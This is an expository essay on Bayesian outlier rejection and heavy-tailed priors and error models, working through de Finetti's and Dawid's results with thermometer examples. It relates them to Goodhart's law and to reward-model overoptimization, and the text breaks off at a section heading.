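# Bayesian outlier rejection and heavy-tailed models as forerunners of Goodhart tail results

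## A score as the sum of true value and error

Bayesian outlier rejection deals with measurements far from what the observer expected. Either the true value is extreme or the measurement has gone wrong. Under Bayes' theorem, the probability of each explanation depends on the tails of the distributions of the true value and the error, meaning how quickly the probability of very large values falls. Bruno de Finetti worked through a simple case in 1961, and O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) reviewed the next half-century of theorems in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. AI researchers later reached closely related mathematics by studying what happens when someone picks whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that tails matter there too.

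Both literatures start from the equation U = V + X. For a cheap thermometer outside a kitchen window, U is the reading, V is the true air temperature, and X is the thermometer's error. A person reading it sees only U and wants to know V.

She is not starting from nothing. It is a June afternoon, and June afternoons in her town are usually around 20°C. Her beliefs about V before she looks form the prior, with density g (a density is a curve whose height gives the relative probability of each value). The error has a density of its own, f. If the thermometer shows u, then a true temperature of v requires an error of exactly u − v, so the likelihood of v, meaning how well v accounts for the reading, is f(u − v). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two:

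posterior density of v ∝ g(v) × f(u − v)

The posterior is her belief about V after the reading. Its mean is the conditional expectation E[V | U = u], which is also the average true temperature over all afternoons when the thermometer shows u.

Suppose both distributions are normal, the familiar bell curve. The prior has mean 20 and standard deviation 4, and the error has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The posterior mean is then

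E[V | U = u] = 20 + (u − 20) × 16/(16 + 9)

where 16 and 9 are the two variances, the squares of the standard deviations. A reading of 30 gives 26.4. She credits 64% of the surprise to the weather and puts the other 36% down to the thermometer, and those shares stay the same whatever the reading.

All this assumes that V and X are independent, so the size of the error carries no information about the temperature. Real thermometers can violate this assumption. Direct sun, for example, raises the reading most on days that are already hot. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption and found that dependence changes little when V and X are both normal, but can do real damage when the error has a heavy tail.

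### Selecting on the score

A traveller now has readings from many thousands of towns, all with the same two distributions, and visits only those whose thermometers show 35 degrees or more. About one town in 740 qualifies. Among these towns, the average reading is 36.4 and the average true temperature is 30.5. The average error is therefore 5.9 degrees, though it is zero across all the towns, because selecting for high readings favours thermometers that read too high as well as towns that are hot.

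A score that is the sum of true value and error is the simplest case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it "for control purposes". The best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, though Majka and El-Mhamdi trace the rewording to Keith Hoskin a year earlier. The phrase has since spread well beyond central banking, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) complain in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that its meaning is perhaps no longer clear. They distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional form, selecting on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, and they model the proxy as the goal plus normal noise. The other three involve a relationship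 that changes at extreme values, an intervention that breaks a causal link, and other agents who game the measure.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional form of Goodhart's law the most fundamental of the four, and unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and treats it as the easiest form to beat, since a Bayes estimate already allows for the noise. Both views are right in the normal case. Bayes' theorem spares the traveller disappointment, because she can work out in advance that her 36-degree towns will feel like 30. But the posterior mean rises steadily with the reading, so the towns with the highest readings are still her best choices and her itinerary doesn't change.

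That steady rise can be tested. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied reward models, learned functions that score an AI system's outputs, and derived the same variance formula for them. If normal noise were the only source of error, true quality would rise whenever the proxy score did, but in the experiments it did not always rise. The paper concludes that either the noise breaks the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is at work. Noise with a heavier tail than the normal distribution, for example, would break those assumptions.

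### Light and heavy tails

Suppose the kitchen thermometer shows 60°C. The normal model puts the true temperature at 45.6, with a posterior standard deviation of 2.4, the same as for the reading of 30. This would require both an afternoon 6.4 standard deviations hotter than usual and a thermometer error of 4.8 standard deviations. No householder would believe this; she would assume that the thermometer had broken. O'Hagan and Pericchi describe this as typical of models built from normal distributions, which compromise between two sources of information even when the result conflicts with both.

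The problem is how fast the normal density falls. It is proportional to exp(−x²/2), where x is the distance from the centre in standard deviations, so each further step out reduces the density by a larger factor than the last. The double exponential, or Laplace, distribution has density proportional to exp(−|x|), so each step reduces the density by the same factor. The tails of a Student t distribution fall more slowly, as a power of x. With d degrees of freedom, the probability of exceeding a large x shrinks like 1/x^d, so d is the tail index, and a smaller d means a heavier tail. The Cauchy distribution is the t with one degree of freedom, and its tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

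| Probability of exceeding | 3 units | 5 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.00135 | 0.00000029 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Double exponential | 0.025 | 0.0034 | 0.000023 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.029 | 0.0077 | 0.0011 |
| Cauchy | 0.10 | 0.063 | 0.032 |

The t distribution is about 21 times as likely as the normal to produce a value above 3 units, and roughly 27,000 times as likely to produce one above 5. Values above 10 occur about once in 940 draws from the t distribution and effectively never from the normal. Part of the gap arises because this t distribution is wider, with a standard deviation of 1.73. But even when it is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, about 1 draw in 4,800 exceeds 10.

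A distribution is usually called heavy-tailed if its tail probability falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that exp(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive s. The t and Cauchy distributions meet this definition. The normal and the double exponential count as light-tailed here, though the double exponential is a borderline case (the product shrinks for any s below 1). Usage varies between fields. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), for example, applies "thick-tailed" to anything heavier than a normal and uses other names for the more severe classes.

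The double exponential and the t are nearly equal at 3 units but differ by a factor of almost 50 at 10. Most observed values are not extreme, so they provide little evidence about which is right. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi likewise point out that investigators in clinical trials may know a good deal about a prior's location and scale but very little about its tails, which are crucial when the prior and the data conflict.

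### One big part or two moderate ones

When two independent standard normal variables have a surprisingly large sum, such as 6, the most likely explanation is that both contributed equally. The joint density of a pair (v, x) is proportional to exp(−(v² + x²)/2), so the most likely pair has the smallest sum of squares. That sum is 18 for (3, 3) and 36 for (6, 0), which makes the even split e⁹, or about 8,100, times as likely. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* reaches the same conclusion by comparing the probability of two separate 3-sigma events, about 1.8 in a million, with that of a single 6-sigma event, about one in a billion.

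With double exponentials, the density depends only on |v| + |x|, which is the same for every split of a positive total into two positive parts. These splits are therefore all equally likely, which makes the exponential a natural border.

Beyond the border, an uneven split is more likely than an even one. For two t variables with 3 degrees of freedom that add up to 20, the pair (20, 0) is 77 times as likely as (10, 10). Two strangers with a combined height of 4.1 metres are most likely both about 2.05 metres tall, but for two strangers with a combined wealth of $36 million, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the most likely split as roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, gives a similar example with fifty students. If their heights sum to about 300 feet, many of them are tall, but if their Instagram followers sum to 1,025,000,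 one of them is probably a celebrity. He calls the first pattern the conspiracy principle and the second the catastrophe principle.

The second pattern comes from subexponentiality, a property slightly stronger than a heavy tail. A distribution is subexponential if, as t grows, the probability that the sum of two independent draws exceeds t approaches twice the probability that a single draw does. A very large sum is then large because one of the two draws is, and it could be either one. Student t distributions are subexponential, as are most heavy-tailed distributions in practical use. However, *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows that one large part can also dominate the sum outside the heavy-tailed class.

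The economist Scott Sumner held that extreme events generally have several causes, and one of his examples was Bob Beamon's long jump of 8.9 metres in 1968. Cunningham (2026), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, replies that extreme events typically have a single cause, because several causes are typical of thin tails and Beamon's jump looks like an outlier from a heavier-tailed distribution. It is true that extreme events typically have a single cause if the causes are heavy-tailed. Whether the causes of long jumps or depressions are heavy-tailed is an empirical question, and one record jump is little evidence.

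### Which source gives way

When one part has a heavy tail and the other a light one, a very large sum almost always comes from a huge value of the heavy-tailed part. The central rule of the subject follows from applying this to V and X. When a score and a prior conflict, a Bayesian attributes the surprise to the source with the heavier tail and sets that source's information aside. She therefore falls back on the prior if the error is heavy-tailed and the prior is light-tailed, and believes the observation if the tails are reversed.

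The householder's 60-degree reading illustrates both cases. If her prior stays normal but the error follows a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, stretched by the same factor of 3 as before, the posterior mean drops from 45.6 to about 21.7, which suggests an ordinary June afternoon and a faulty thermometer. If the prior instead follows the t distribution, stretched by 4, and the error is normal, the posterior mean is about 59.1, close enough to the reading that she should be alarmed.

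As the second half of the rule implies, a heavy tail does in a sense make a prior weaker, because it allows for extreme values. A heavy-tailed error distribution allows for thermometers that occasionally fail badly, and a heavy-tailed prior allows for occasional extraordinary weather. When the two sources conflict, the estimate follows the one with the lighter tail. Light-tailed priors allow almost no chance of extreme values, and Fúquene and colleagues say they may be called "dogmatic". They note that with a heavy-tailed prior, applying Bayes' theorem discards irrelevant prior information without a separate decision by the analyst. Shoppers apply the other half of the rule when, as Cunningham observes, they treat a lower price as better value until it is so low that they suspect the goods.

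Suppose a traveller looks for the warmest town by comparing thermometer readings. If the error has a heavy enough tail, the most extreme readings come from broken thermometers in towns no warmer than average. Kwa and colleagues named this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

The rule applies only when the tails differ in more than width. If prior and error are both normal, the estimate is always a weighted average of the prior mean and the reading, however far apart they are. If both follow t distributions with the same degrees of freedom, the posterior for a reading of 60 has two peaks, one near 20 and one near 60, and its mean falls between them, at a temperature she has little reason to believe in. Even with a heavy-tailed error model, a reading of 60 degrees still leaves the estimate 1.7 degrees above the prior mean. The reading's influence disappears only in the limit, as the conflict grows,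 under conditions that the statistician Philip Dawid set out in 1973.

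## De Finetti's outlier: one bad measurement among six

De Finetti described this kind of disappearing influence twelve years before Dawid, for measurements that conflict with one another. An analyst has six measurements of one quantity: 1.5, 2.6, 0.3, 0.9, 2.2 and 25.5. She has no prior opinion about the true value, so the first five measurements play the role that the prior played for the householder, and 25.5 conflicts with them.

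Suppose first that the errors are normal with variance 1. The posterior mean is then the plain average, 5.5, and the 95% interval runs from 4.7 to 6.3. The first five measurements alone give a mean of 1.5 and an interval from 0.6 to 2.4. The interval from all six contains none of the measurements and doesn't even overlap the interval from the five. A true value of 5.5 would mean that five measurements all fell short by at least 2.9 standard deviations while the sixth overshot by 20. Nor does the posterior give any warning of trouble, since its variance is 1/6 whatever the six numbers are. (If the measurements share one unknown variance, the interval widens but stays centred on 5.5.)

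The traditional remedy was to delete the outlying value. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, noted that statisticians had been proposing criteria for this for a hundred years and had always seemed to regard them as something like significance tests. He suggested treating them as insurance policies, where the analyst accepts slightly worse estimates from good data as the premium for protection against bad data.

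Any such rule needs a cutoff, and cutoffs give odd results in small samples. Suppose the analyst deletes a sixth measurement if it lies more than 3 units from the average of the other five. As that measurement moves past 4.5, the estimate drops abruptly from 2.0 to 1.5. Suppose she instead measures distance from the average of all six, in standard deviations computed from the same six numbers. The outlier then inflates the standard deviation to 9.8, so it lies only 2.03 standard deviations from the average. With six measurements, no value can lie more than 2.04 standard deviations from the average, so a three-standard-deviation rule would never delete anything.

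De Finetti's alternative needs no cutoff. He set it out in "The Bayesian Approach to the Rejection of Outliers", a paper for a symposium held in Berkeley from 20 June to 30 July 1960, according to the *Proceedings of the Fourth Berkeley Symposium on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (1961).

### The same data with heavier-tailed errors

The effect of his approach is easiest to see if we replace the normal errors with Student t errors with 5 degrees of freedom, then move the sixth measurement steadily outwards while keeping the other five fixed.

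| Sixth measurement | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Mean with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 0.23 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 0.27 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 1.68 | 0.26 | 2.92 |
| 25.5 | 1.57 | 0.26 | 5.50 |
| Infinity | 1.51 | 0.26 | Infinity |

The two models nearly agree at first. Both estimates rise as the sixth measurement moves outwards to a little beyond 4. After that, the t estimate falls back towards 1.51, the estimate from the first five measurements alone. For the original value of 25.5, the t model's 95% interval is roughly 0.6 to 2.6, close to the interval from those five.

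The difference comes from the likelihoods. With normal errors, a measurement of 25.5 favours a true value of 2.4 over one of 0.6 by a factor of nearly six billion billion, which outweighs the evidence from the other five measurements. With t errors the factor is about 1.6, because either true value would require an enormous error, and in a heavy-tailed distribution the slightly larger error is not much less likely than the smaller one.

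### A separate variance for each measurement

De Finetti reached this behaviour by a different route, starting from normal errors. He supposed that each measurement has its own error variance, which the analyst doesn't know. One measurement may come from a careful observer, and another from a careless one or a damaged instrument.

If she did know the variances, the estimate would be a weighted average:

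estimate = (w₁u₁ + … + w₆u₆) / (w₁ + … + w₆), where wᵢ = 1/σᵢ²

Here uᵢ is a measurement and σᵢ² is its error variance, so precise measurements get more weight. Since she doesn't know the variances, she has to infer them along with the true value. A small variance would usually produce a measurement close to the others. A measurement 24 units away would be nearly impossible with a variance of 1 and unremarkable with a variance of 500, so its distance is evidence that its variance is large. The further out it lies, the larger its variance probably is and the less weight it gets, with the weight falling to zero in the limit.

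A particular choice of distribution for the variances turns this argument into the t model exactly. Write λ for the precision, 1/σ², and let λ follow a gamma distribution with shape d/2 and rate d/2, a common choice for positive quantities, which here has an average of 1. For a measurement at distance r from the true value, the normal density contributes a factor λ^(1/2) × exp(−λr²/2), and the gamma density contributes λ^(d/2 − 1) × exp(−λd/2). Their product has the form of another gamma density, whose mean is

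expected precision = (d + 1)/(d + r²)

This is the weight that the measurement receives. Averaging over all possible values of λ, by integrating the same product, leaves an error density proportional to

(1 + r²/d)^(−(d + 1)/2)

which is the Student t density with d degrees of freedom. A t distribution is therefore a scale mixture: a normal distribution whose variance is itself random. Its tails are heavy because a few of the variances are very large. With d = 5, the median variance is 1.15, but about one measurement in 127 has a variance above 10.

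With 5 degrees of freedom, the weight is 6/(5 + r²), where r is the distance from the true value. A measurement one unit away gets a weight of 1. The outlier, 24 units away, gets a weight of about 0.01, which corresponds to an error standard deviation of nearly 10. It has about 0.2% of the total weight, compared with 17% in the plain average.

The weights depend on the true value, and the estimate of the true value depends on the weights, but this apparent circularity is harmless in this example. If the analyst computes the weights from the bad estimate of 5.5, the weighted average is 2.0. New weights based on 2.0 give 1.7, and after a few more rounds the estimate settles at 1.57. This works because the five ordinary measurements are much closer to 5.5 than the outlier is, so together they get most of the weight in the first round, and their share grows with each round.

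The Gibbs sampler, a random version of the same loop, made these models practical. It draws each unknown in turn, given the current values of the others. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) applied it to several outlier models, including the t distribution and a "contaminated" normal in which a small fraction of the data has a different distribution, and found it easy to implement. Treating the fraction of outliers as unknown requires only a minor change to the algorithm.

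### Why the estimate and its variance both rise and fall

A measurement's pull on the estimate is proportional to its weight times its distance, r. With normal errors of variance 1, the weight is always 1, so the pull grows in proportion to the distance. With the t errors, the pull is 6r/(5 + r²), which reaches a maximum of 1.34 at a distance of about 2.2 and then declines, falling to 0.25 at 24 units. This is why the posterior mean in the table peaks when the sixth measurement is a little above 4.

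The variance peaks slightly further out, when the sixth measurement is around 5.5. In 1981, O'Hagan interpreted this peak as indecision, because the measurement is too far out to accept comfortably but not far enough out to dismiss.

A simpler scale mixture illustrates the indecision. Suppose the analyst knows the first five measurements are sound, with error variance 1. The sixth is sound with probability 0.95, and otherwise faulty with error variance 100. If the sixth measurement is 3, the odds are 69 to 1 that it is sound, and the posterior variance is 0.17. If it is 10, it is almost certainly faulty, and the posterior variance is 0.20 because only five useful measurements remain.

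When the sixth measurement is 5, the odds that it is faulty are about even. The analyst would estimate 2.08 if she knew it was sound and 1.51 if she knew it was faulty. The variance within each case averages 0.18, and not knowing which case applies adds 0.08, for a total of 0.26. The t distribution allows a continuous range of error variances instead of two, but the posterior variance peaks for the same reason. More evidence can therefore leave a Bayesian less certain. With t errors, the posterior variance is 0.255 after five measurements and rises to 0.271 after a sixth measurement of 5.

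The table also shows Anscombe's insurance premium. When the sixth measurement is 2, which agrees with the other five, the posterior variance is 0.20 under the t model and 0.17 with normal errors. Part of this increase comes from the t distribution here being wider than the normal, so the heavy tail itself accounts for only some of the difference.

### From an observation to a theorem

Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, credit de Finetti with first observing this behaviour and Dennis Lindley with suggesting, in 1968, that replacing normal distributions with heavy-tailed ones would make the posterior more robust to anomalies such as outliers. This was useful advice because an analyst who starts with a t distribution gets the shrinking weights automatically, without having to model the separate variances explicitly.

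Neither contribution established which distributions lead to outlier rejection. De Finetti's reasoning was informal, and it is persuasive enough that a reader can miss that an unknown variance is not sufficient. In the simpler mixture, no measurement can have a variance above 100, so its weight cannot fall below 0.01. At that weight, a measurement of 10 or 25.5 barely affects the estimate, but a sixth measurement of 10,000 would raise it to about 21.5. Rejecting an outlier completely as it grows without bound requires a distribution that allows arbitrarily large variances.

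Even a variance with no upper limit does not guarantee rejection. If the variance follows an exponential distribution, the errors follow a double exponential distribution. With density proportional to exp(−|r|), a measurement at distance r has weight 1/|r|. This weight shrinks to zero, as de Finetti's argument requires, but the measurement's pull is weight times distance, which stays at 1 however far out it lies. For the six numbers, the most probable true values are those between 1.5 and 2.2, and they would be the same if the outlier were 25 million. The outlier's influence is bounded, but rejection requires the weight to fall faster than the distance grows.

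The outcome also depends on what the analyst is estimating. Suppose she knows the centre of the measurements and is estimating their spread, s. Andrade and O'Hagan proved that the effect of one observation from a t distribution with d degrees of freedom then doesn't vanish as the observation becomes more extreme. In the limit, it multiplies the prior density of s by s^d, a factor that doesn't depend on the observation's size. The theorem requires the prior's upper tail to be slightly lighter than is needed to make the resulting distribution proper. If the prior for s is lognormal with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, and d is 5, the median approaches 1.22 as the observation becomes more extreme.

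Andrade and O'Hagan attribute the difference to how location and spread act on the error. A location is added to the error, and adding 2 to an error of a million barely changes how likely the result is. A spread multiplies the error, so doubling the spread changes the probability of an extreme observation by a large factor, however far out it is. The true value in the six-number example is a location, so complete rejection is possible. Dawid supplied the missing conditions for that case in 1973.

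## Dawid's theorem: one extreme observation against a prior

Dawid considered a single reading, u, which is the sum of a true value V with prior density g and an independent error with density f. He proved that if f and g meet three conditions, the posterior density of V tends to g(v) at every v as u goes to infinity. A sufficiently large reading therefore leaves the observer's beliefs about V almost unchanged. Dawid published the proof in a four-page *Biometrika* paper, listed in his *Publications* as "Posterior expectations for large observations".

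Most of the later work on the theorem has gone into finding out which densities qualify.

### What the error and the prior must satisfy

Andrade and O'Hagan restate Dawid's conditions in a convenient form. One is that the error density becomes locally flat far from its centre. For all v within any fixed distance of zero,

f(u − v)/f(u) → 1 as u → ∞

An error of 999 must therefore be almost exactly as likely as an error of 1,000. The Cauchy density is 1.23 times as high at 9 as at 10, but only 1.02 times as high at 99 as at 100. For the normal density, the same two ratios are about 13,000 and 10⁴³, so they grow, whereas the theorem requires them to approach 1. The double exponential also fails because its ratio stays at 2.7.

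Dawid also required that, beyond some point B, the density never rise by more than a constant factor M, so that f(y′) < M f(y) whenever y′ > y > B. This rules out an error density whose bumps grow ever higher relative to the dips before them. With such a density, the best explanation of a reading in a dip could be a very low true value plus an error large enough to reach the next bump.

The remaining condition compares the prior with the error, and it is easiest to understand through the likelihood ratio. A reading of u favours a true value of v over a true value of 0 by a factor of f(u − v)/f(u). Let k(v) be the largest value that this factor can take for any reading at all:

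k(v) = sup over y of f(y − v)/f(y)

So k(v) is the strongest evidence that one reading could provide for v over 0. With normal errors, k(v) is infinite because the factor exp(uv − v²/2) grows without limit as u increases. With Cauchy errors, k(v) lies between v² + 1 and v² + 2. No reading, however extreme, can then favour a true value of 10 over 0 by more than 102 to 1, whereas a standard normal prior favours 0 over 10 by about 5 × 10²¹ to 1.

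Dawid's condition is that the prior must fall fast enough to outweigh this ceiling over the whole range of v:

∫ k(v) g(v) dv < ∞

For Cauchy errors, this amounts to requiring that the prior have a finite variance.

### Why the posterior returns to the prior

The proof starts from the fact that the posterior is proportional to g(v) f(u − v). Written out in full, and with the numerator and denominator both divided by f(u), it is

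posterior density of v = g(v) r(v) / ∫ g(w) r(w) dw, where r(v) = f(u − v)/f(u)

The numerator is straightforward. By flatness, r(v) tends to 1 for each fixed v, so the numerator tends to g(v).

The denominator may not have the required limit, because it integrates over all w, including values close to the reading u. There the required error is small and r(w) is very large. At w = u, r(w) equals f(0)/f(u), which is 1 + u² for Cauchy errors. The integrand therefore has one lump near the prior and another near the reading, and the proof has to show that the second lump's contribution vanishes as u grows.

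The other two conditions let us take the limit inside the integral. When w is negative, u − w is larger than u, so the limit on late rises keeps r(w) below M once u is large. When w is positive, r(w) is at most k(w). The integrand therefore stays below a function that has a finite integral and does not depend on the reading, so Lebesgue's dominated convergence theorem applies. Since r(w) tends to 1, the denominator tends to the integral of g, which is 1, and the posterior tends to g(v).

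For a standard normal prior and Cauchy errors, the denominator is 1.09 at a reading of 6 and 1.0008 at a reading of 60. Multiplying it by f(u) gives the overall density of readings at u. In the limit, readings of a given extreme size are as common as errors of that size, because errors produce nearly all of them.

### Swapping the prior and the error

Given the reading u, the density of the error at x is proportional to f(x) g(u − x), which is the expression for the density of X with f and g exchanged. If the tail of g is flat enough and the tail of f is thin enough relative to it, Dawid's theorem applies to X, and the posterior of the error tends to f.

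In that case the observer concludes that the instrument made an ordinary error. She believes the true value is the reading minus that error, as she would if she had started with no prior opinion. This limit explains the householder's alarming estimate of 59.1 degrees when her prior followed a t distribution and her error was normal. Desgagné and Angers (2007), in *Conflicting information and location parameter inference*, express the symmetry in their notation by treating the centre of the prior as another observation, which can also be an outlier.

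The theorem therefore cannot be used to decide whether to trust a surprising reading, because the observer already decided that, perhaps without noticing, when she chose the two distributions.

### Three posteriors for a reading of 6

Suppose the prior is centred on 0 and every distribution has its standard scale. A reading of 6 then leads to very different posteriors depending on the choice of tails.

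If the prior and the error are both normal, the posterior is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.71. The observer is then 84% sure that the true value lies between 2 and 4, a range that neither source of information supports. The prior gave that range a probability of 2.3%, and the error density gives errors between 2 and 4 the same probability.

With Cauchy errors instead of normal ones, the posterior has a single peak at 0.34 and a standard deviation of 1.03. It nearly coincides with the prior, which has its peak at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The theorem's limit therefore already describes the posterior well at a distance of six units.

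If the prior and the reading's error are both Cauchy, the posterior has two equal peaks, at 0.17 and 5.83, and the density midway between them is 36% of the peak height. The mean is 3, as in the normal case, but the probability of a value between 2 and 4 is only 13%. The standard deviation is 3.2, more than four times as large as under the normal model. Either the prior or the reading is badly wrong, and the observer has no grounds for deciding which. With these two distributions, the posterior has a second peak whenever the reading is more than 2 units from the centre of the prior.

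The tie between the prior and the reading persists however extreme the reading is. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, proved that if f is subexponential and g(v)/f(v) tends to a positive constant α in both tails, the denominator in Dawid's proof tends to 1 + α instead of 1. For two standard Cauchy densities α is 1, so the denominator tends to 2 (at a reading of 6 it is 1.85). The posterior density near the prior then tends to half of g(v), and the other half of the probability stays near the reading. At a reading of 60 the two peaks are almost completely separate, with the density midway between them at 0.4% of their height.

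### Precision and tail weight

Now suppose the observer uses an instrument whose error distribution has the same shape but half the scale. The table shows her posterior mean with each instrument for an unremarkable reading of 1 and for the conflicting reading of 6.

| Prior and error | Reading 1 | Reading 1, error halved | Reading 6 | Reading 6, error halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 0.500 | 0.800 | 3.000 | 4.800 |
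| Normal prior, Cauchy error | 0.446 | 0.647 | 0.354 | 0.365 |
| Both Cauchy | 0.500 | 0.667 | 3.000 | 4.000 |

At a reading of 1 the better instrument earns more trust under all three models. At a reading of 6 it still does so under the normal model, where precision is all that counts. But with a normal prior and Cauchy errors, doubling the precision moves the estimate by only about 0.01. Andrade and O'Hagan describe the general pattern: the variance usually determines how much weight a source gets, but tail weight is what matters once the sources conflict. (The Cauchy distribution has no variance, so its scale plays that part here.)

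Scale still matters in the bottom row because the tails there fall at the same rate. Halving the error raises α from 1 to 2, so for very large readings the share of probability near the reading rises from a half to two-thirds. A more precise instrument increases this share but cannot bring it to one.

The model with a normal prior and Cauchy errors rejects the reading quickly because a Cauchy tail is very heavy. Dawid's theorem describes only a limit and gives no rate. A t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom also meets all three conditions against a normal prior, yet at moderate distances it behaves much like a normal distribution. With those errors, the most probable true value is 2.55 for a reading of 6, 2.44 for a reading of 12, and still 0.52 for a reading of 60. An analyst who wants protection against errors of a realistic size therefore has to choose a tail that is heavy enough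 at that size, without help from the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that she knows the scale of the errors. If she has many readings and must estimate their common scale, σ, along with the true value, an outlier can do harm without moving her estimate of the true value much, because it makes σ look larger and the good readings look less precise than they are. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) shows that with t errors, each extreme outlier leaves a factor of σ^d in the likelihood, where d is the degrees of freedom, and so calls the t model only partially robust. Andrade and O'Hagan found the same factor for the spread on its own.

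Taking logarithms does not make Dawid's theorem apply to a scale parameter, as Andrade and O'Hagan explain. It turns a scale that multiplies the error into a location that is added to it, but it also turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which is not flat enough for the theorem. According to *A Simple Proof of Posterior Robustness* (2023), rejecting outliers completely when the scale is unknown requires an error density that falls roughly like 1/|x|, apart from logarithmic factors. That is about as slowly as a density can fall and still integrate to 1, and the Cauchy density, which falls like 1/x², falls too fast.

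### Conditions that are easier to check

Even with a known scale, Dawid's comparison of prior and error is awkward to use because finding k(v) requires searching over every possible reading. In 1979, O'Hagan removed most of this work by assuming that the error density f is positive and continuous, that it decreases in both tails far enough out, and that the slope of log f increases beyond some point in the upper tail.

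The slope of log f, with its sign reversed, is the pull of a measurement on the estimate, so O'Hagan's assumption about the slope means that this pull eventually stops growing. In de Finetti's example with 5 degrees of freedom, the pull began to decline at a distance of about 2.2. Together with flatness, these assumptions imply that k(v) is at most a constant divided by f(v) when v is large. One can then ignore k and check whether the integral of g(v)/f(v) is finite in the upper tail, which directly compares the two densities.

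Andrade and O'Hagan simplified the check further in 2006 by using regular variation, a precise version of the idea that a tail behaves like a power. A density f varies regularly with index −ρ if, for every positive λ,

f(λx)/f(x) → λ^(−ρ) as x → ∞

Doubling a large Cauchy error divides its density by about 4, so ρ is 2. Doubling a large t error with 3 degrees of freedom divides its density by about 16, so ρ is 4. Flatness follows because going from u to u − v multiplies the error by 1 − v/u, which tends to 1 as u grows.

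Regular variation describes only the tail, so Andrade and O'Hagan kept O'Hagan's assumptions about the rest of the density. They then needed only the prior's tail to be light or to fall like a power greater than ρ + 1. A normal prior always meets this condition. If the prior and error are both t distributions, the prior meets it when its degrees of freedom exceed the error's by more than one.

The test is convenient, but it asks for more than the result requires. Desgagné and Angers showed that, for a broad class of error densities, the prior is thin enough if

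g(v)/f(v) → 0 as v → ∞

Their class consists of densities that satisfy flatness and two further conditions. One is that the upper tail, or another tail that stays within constant factors of it, must be logarithmically convex, which is again the idea of a pull that doesn't grow. The other limits how likely two errors of size z/2 can be compared with a single error of size z. For some constant M and some proper density q,

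f(z/2)² ≤ M f(z) q(z/2) for all large z

This condition limits how much more likely two moderate parts can be than one large one. Desgagné and Angers add that densities satisfying flatness usually satisfy the other two conditions too.

Andrade and Omey later proved a version for subexponential errors, and their argument shows why the ratio is enough. They also had a practical reason to consider tails lighter than power laws, which can cause problems with moments and with the convergence of sampling algorithms. Subexponential densities include lighter-tailed ones such as the lognormal, which falls faster than any power but more slowly than any exponential.

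If g/f tends to zero in both tails, then for any small ε > 0, g(v) is less than ε f(v) beyond some distance. In that outer region, the integral of g(v) f(u − v) is less than ε times the integral of f(v) f(u − v). Taken over all v, the integral of f(v) f(u − v) is the density at u of the sum of two independent errors, which for subexponential errors is about 2f(u) when u is large. After division by f(u), the outer region contributes at most about 2ε to the denominator. Since ε is arbitrary, the contribution from the lump near the reading tends to zero as u grows. Dawid needed a ceiling on the evidence for every v, whereas this argument uses the 2f(u) approximation instead.

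Desgagné and Angers' conditions are also one-sided. For a very high reading, only the upper tails of the error and the prior matter. Suppose sunlight occasionally makes a thermometer read far too high, but nothing makes it read far too low. Its error density could have a heavy upper tail and a normal lower tail. With a normal prior, the householder would then dismiss an absurdly high reading but compromise between the prior and an absurdly low one.

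Under the theorem's conditions, the posterior probability of every interval tends to its prior probability as the reading grows. The posterior probability that the true value lies within any fixed distance of the reading tends to zero.

A t prior with 2 degrees of freedom and Cauchy errors, which have 1, illustrate what the weaker condition adds. Dawid's condition fails because the prior has infinite variance. The prior also narrowly fails the test from regular variation, because it has exactly one more degree of freedom than the errors. But g(v)/f(v) is about π/v for large v, which tends to zero, so the posterior converges to the prior. About 3% of the posterior probability lies near a reading of 100, and about 0.3% near a reading of 1,000. The posterior mean nevertheless stays about 3 units above the prior mean as the reading grows, because 3% of 100 and 0.3% of 1,000 are both 3.

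## What happens to the posterior mean

A posterior can return to the prior even though its mean does not. With the t prior and Cauchy errors above, the mean stayed about 3 units too high no matter how extreme the reading was. This matters because most decisions depend on expected values. For example, a traveller choosing between two towns, or a buyer deciding what to pay for something of uncertain worth, compares posterior means.

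The householder's thermometer illustrates three ways the posterior mean can behave. In all three cases, her prior is normal with mean 20 and standard deviation 4. The errors are normal with standard deviation 3, double exponential with the same standard deviation, or t with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled by 3 as before.

| Reading | Estimate, normal errors | Estimate, double exponential errors | Estimate, t errors |
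|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26.4 | 26.2 | 24.8 |
| 33 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 25.0 |
| 40 | 32.8 | 27.5 | 23.7 |
| 60 | 45.6 | 27.5 | 21.7 |
| 100 | 71.2 | 27.5 | 20.8 |

At a reading of 30 the three estimates lie within 1.6 degrees of one another. At 100 they are 50 degrees apart.

### Normal errors never let go

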